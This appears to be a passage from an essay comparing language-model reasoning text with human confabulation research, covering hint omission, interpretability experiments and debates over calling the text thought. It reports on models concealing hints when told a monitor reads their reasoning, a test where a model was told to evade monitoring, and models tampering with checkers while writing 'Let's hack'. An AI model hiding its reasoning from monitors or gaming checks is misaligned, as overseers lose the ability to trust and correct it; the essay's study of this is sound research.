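When a model leaves a hint out of its reasoning, the hint is still in its input, and the model's hidden states may represent it throughout. The hint may have influenced the answer without being available for the model to put into words, like the line lengths in Anthropic's experiments before anyone asked about them. It may have been available but left out because people seldom mention such things in the training text. Or the model's training or instructions may have favoured leaving it out. The reasoning text could be the same in every case, so we can't assume that a model's omission is innocent just because people who confabulate are sincere.

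OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring.

Research on human confabulation can't show how likely concealment is outside such tests, because the psychologists mostly chose situations in which people had little reason to lie. Where participants might have been hiding something, as in the choice-blindness experiments, the researchers treated this as a problem to rule out. Their results show how often people are sincerely wrong. How often people lie depends on what they hope to gain and whether they expect to be caught. In a model, concealment depends on what its developers rewarded and on its instructions, both of which can change from one release to the next.

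Experiments on the model itself can test whether it leaves out a hint because it is unable to report it. Suppose a model mentions a hint in half its runs, but hardly ever when the prompt says that a monitor is reading its reasoning. Inability would be a poor explanation for the difference, because the hint is the same in both conditions. Researchers could also check whether the model's hidden states contain the hint in a form that the model can normally report.

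### What an experimenter can do to a model

A shopper can't choose again as if they had never seen the stockings, but a researcher who controls a language model can record all its hidden states, restart it from exactly the same point with the same random choices, and change only one word or one number.

Hanna and colleagues explain that researchers have limited options with human brains. They can study people whose brains are already damaged, or use magnetic pulses to disturb an area from outside the head, which is a coarse method. A finer technique that controls neurons with light is available only in animals.

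A person's explanations often can't be checked, but that doesn't mean a model's can't be. Precise results about a model also tell us little about people. Gurnee and colleagues got Claude to name the wrong language while it still wrote fluent Spanish, but this isn't evidence that people's reports also come from a separate store of information.

Access to a model's internals also has problems. Setting a unit to zero may do damage only because that value never normally occurs in the network, as Kshirsagar suspected in his chess model. Hanna and colleagues prefer to substitute a value from another real prompt. Recording a hidden state is also much easier than interpreting it. For many leading commercial models, only the developer can record or change these internal values, as Singh and colleagues found with Claude.

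### Whether to call the text thought

Kambhampati and colleagues object even to names that imply the comparison, such as "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace". They think these names lead people to assume what they should be testing, give users false confidence, and steer researchers toward the wrong questions. They prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace".

The comparison with people can mislead readers into treating longer reasoning as a sign of more effort. One research group trained a transformer on complicated mazes and then gave it empty ones, with nothing between the start and the goal. A search program needs very few steps to solve these, but the model often failed to solve them after writing extremely long records, sometimes until it ran out of room.

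Their argument about "aha" is weaker. They say that the word can't mark a sudden change of mind, because a model has no such internal state and its next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token. But something in the hidden states made "aha" the likely next token. The model may have just detected an error, or it may only have reached a point in the solution where people often write the word. Researchers could test this, for example by checking whether the hidden states already represent the error before the word appears.

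Quanta Magazine quotes Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He advised calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood something. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, told the magazine that in the company's reasoning models "the model is reasoning like a human would", and dismissed some of the sceptical papers as relying on obsolete models. His criticism may be fair for particular experiments, but a newer model's better answers don't show that it reaches them as a person does.

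Chacón Sartori keeps words normally used for people and ties each one to a measurement. He calls an explanation "grounded" if the mechanism it names matches the changes the experimenter observes. He makes no claim about what the model experiences. This avoids part of McDermott's complaint, because anyone can check whether the word applies. Readers may still take "understanding" in its everyday sense, however carefully Chacón Sartori defines it.

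Kambhampati and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with whether the text leads logically to the answer, not whether models reason like humans. They advise users to check the solution and ignore the text. This is good advice for a maze or a proof, where a program can check the solution. It is less helpful to an overseer who wants to know whether a model cheated, because a solution can pass every check if the model has tampered with the checker. The text can help the overseer even if it isn't a sound argument as a whole, as it did when monitors caught models writing "Let's hack".

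### A language model as a voice without the rest of the mind

Buckner thinks we have been wrong to compare a person with a language model alone instead of with a larger system that contains one. He regards a model trained only on text as a model of the human language faculty, which is one part of a mind. Such a model has no lasting memory of its own past, no stable goals and no senses. It has learned from millions of writers with different opinions, so he calls it an "agent smoothie". If it corresponds to anything in a person, it is the inner voice.

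Inner Monologue is a robot system from Google. One component describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action succeeded, and a language model reads these messages and writes the next step. When asked to put every block in a bowl of a different colour, the system listed which block should go where and then worked through the list. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system why it had failed, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. The words are part of the process by design, because the other components act on them.

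This changes where we should expect confabulation. If someone asked the robot why its arm had dropped a block, the language model would have to answer from the written messages it had received, without access to the calculations that moved the arm. Its position would be closer to that of P.S.'s left hemisphere than Claude's was when it explained a sum it had done itself.

Some evidence supports matching the model to one part of the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reports that researchers can use a language model's internal representations to predict activity in the human language network, though it doesn't claim a one-to-one match. But Han and colleagues found that models also contain groups of neurons for formal, social and physical reasoning, which is more than an inner voice should need. Buckner was also mainly describing older models, such as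 GPT-3, and he accepts that inner speech can't be the only medium of human thought, since people who report little of it can also reason.

### Borrowing the experiments

These objections count against treating models as people, but an experiment designed for people can still be a good test of a model, even if people and models work quite differently. The hint test follows the same logic as the stocking study and doesn't depend on the model having beliefs or a mind. Comparing a model's reports with an observer's guesses only requires that the model and the observer have the same evidence about the model's behaviour.

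Researchers have also applied methods from brain imaging to language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a search for the units that matter for these tasks in 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images, much like the search by Kean's team for each person's language areas. The study compared the effect of disabling those units with that of disabling random units and the least active ones. Without such controls, a fall in accuracy might show only that disabling any units lowers it.

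Methods borrowed from human studies don't always work on language models. Han and colleagues report that an earlier team used this method to find units that matter for language, but got mixed results when looking for units that matter for reasoning. Researchers also can't assume that models will produce the same results as people. People's failure to notice a swapped photograph is a reason to run a similar test on a model, but it doesn't indicate how often the model will fail.

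Findings about models can also suggest hypotheses about people. Buckner describes models that couldn't solve two artificial tasks until researchers trained them to write meaningless filler first, after which they were right 94–100% of the time. He suggests that "um" and similar sounds, which people make more often when a problem is hard, might also help the speaker think. Psychologists could test this by comparing how two groups do on hard problems, one told to avoid such sounds and the other told to avoid some other common word.
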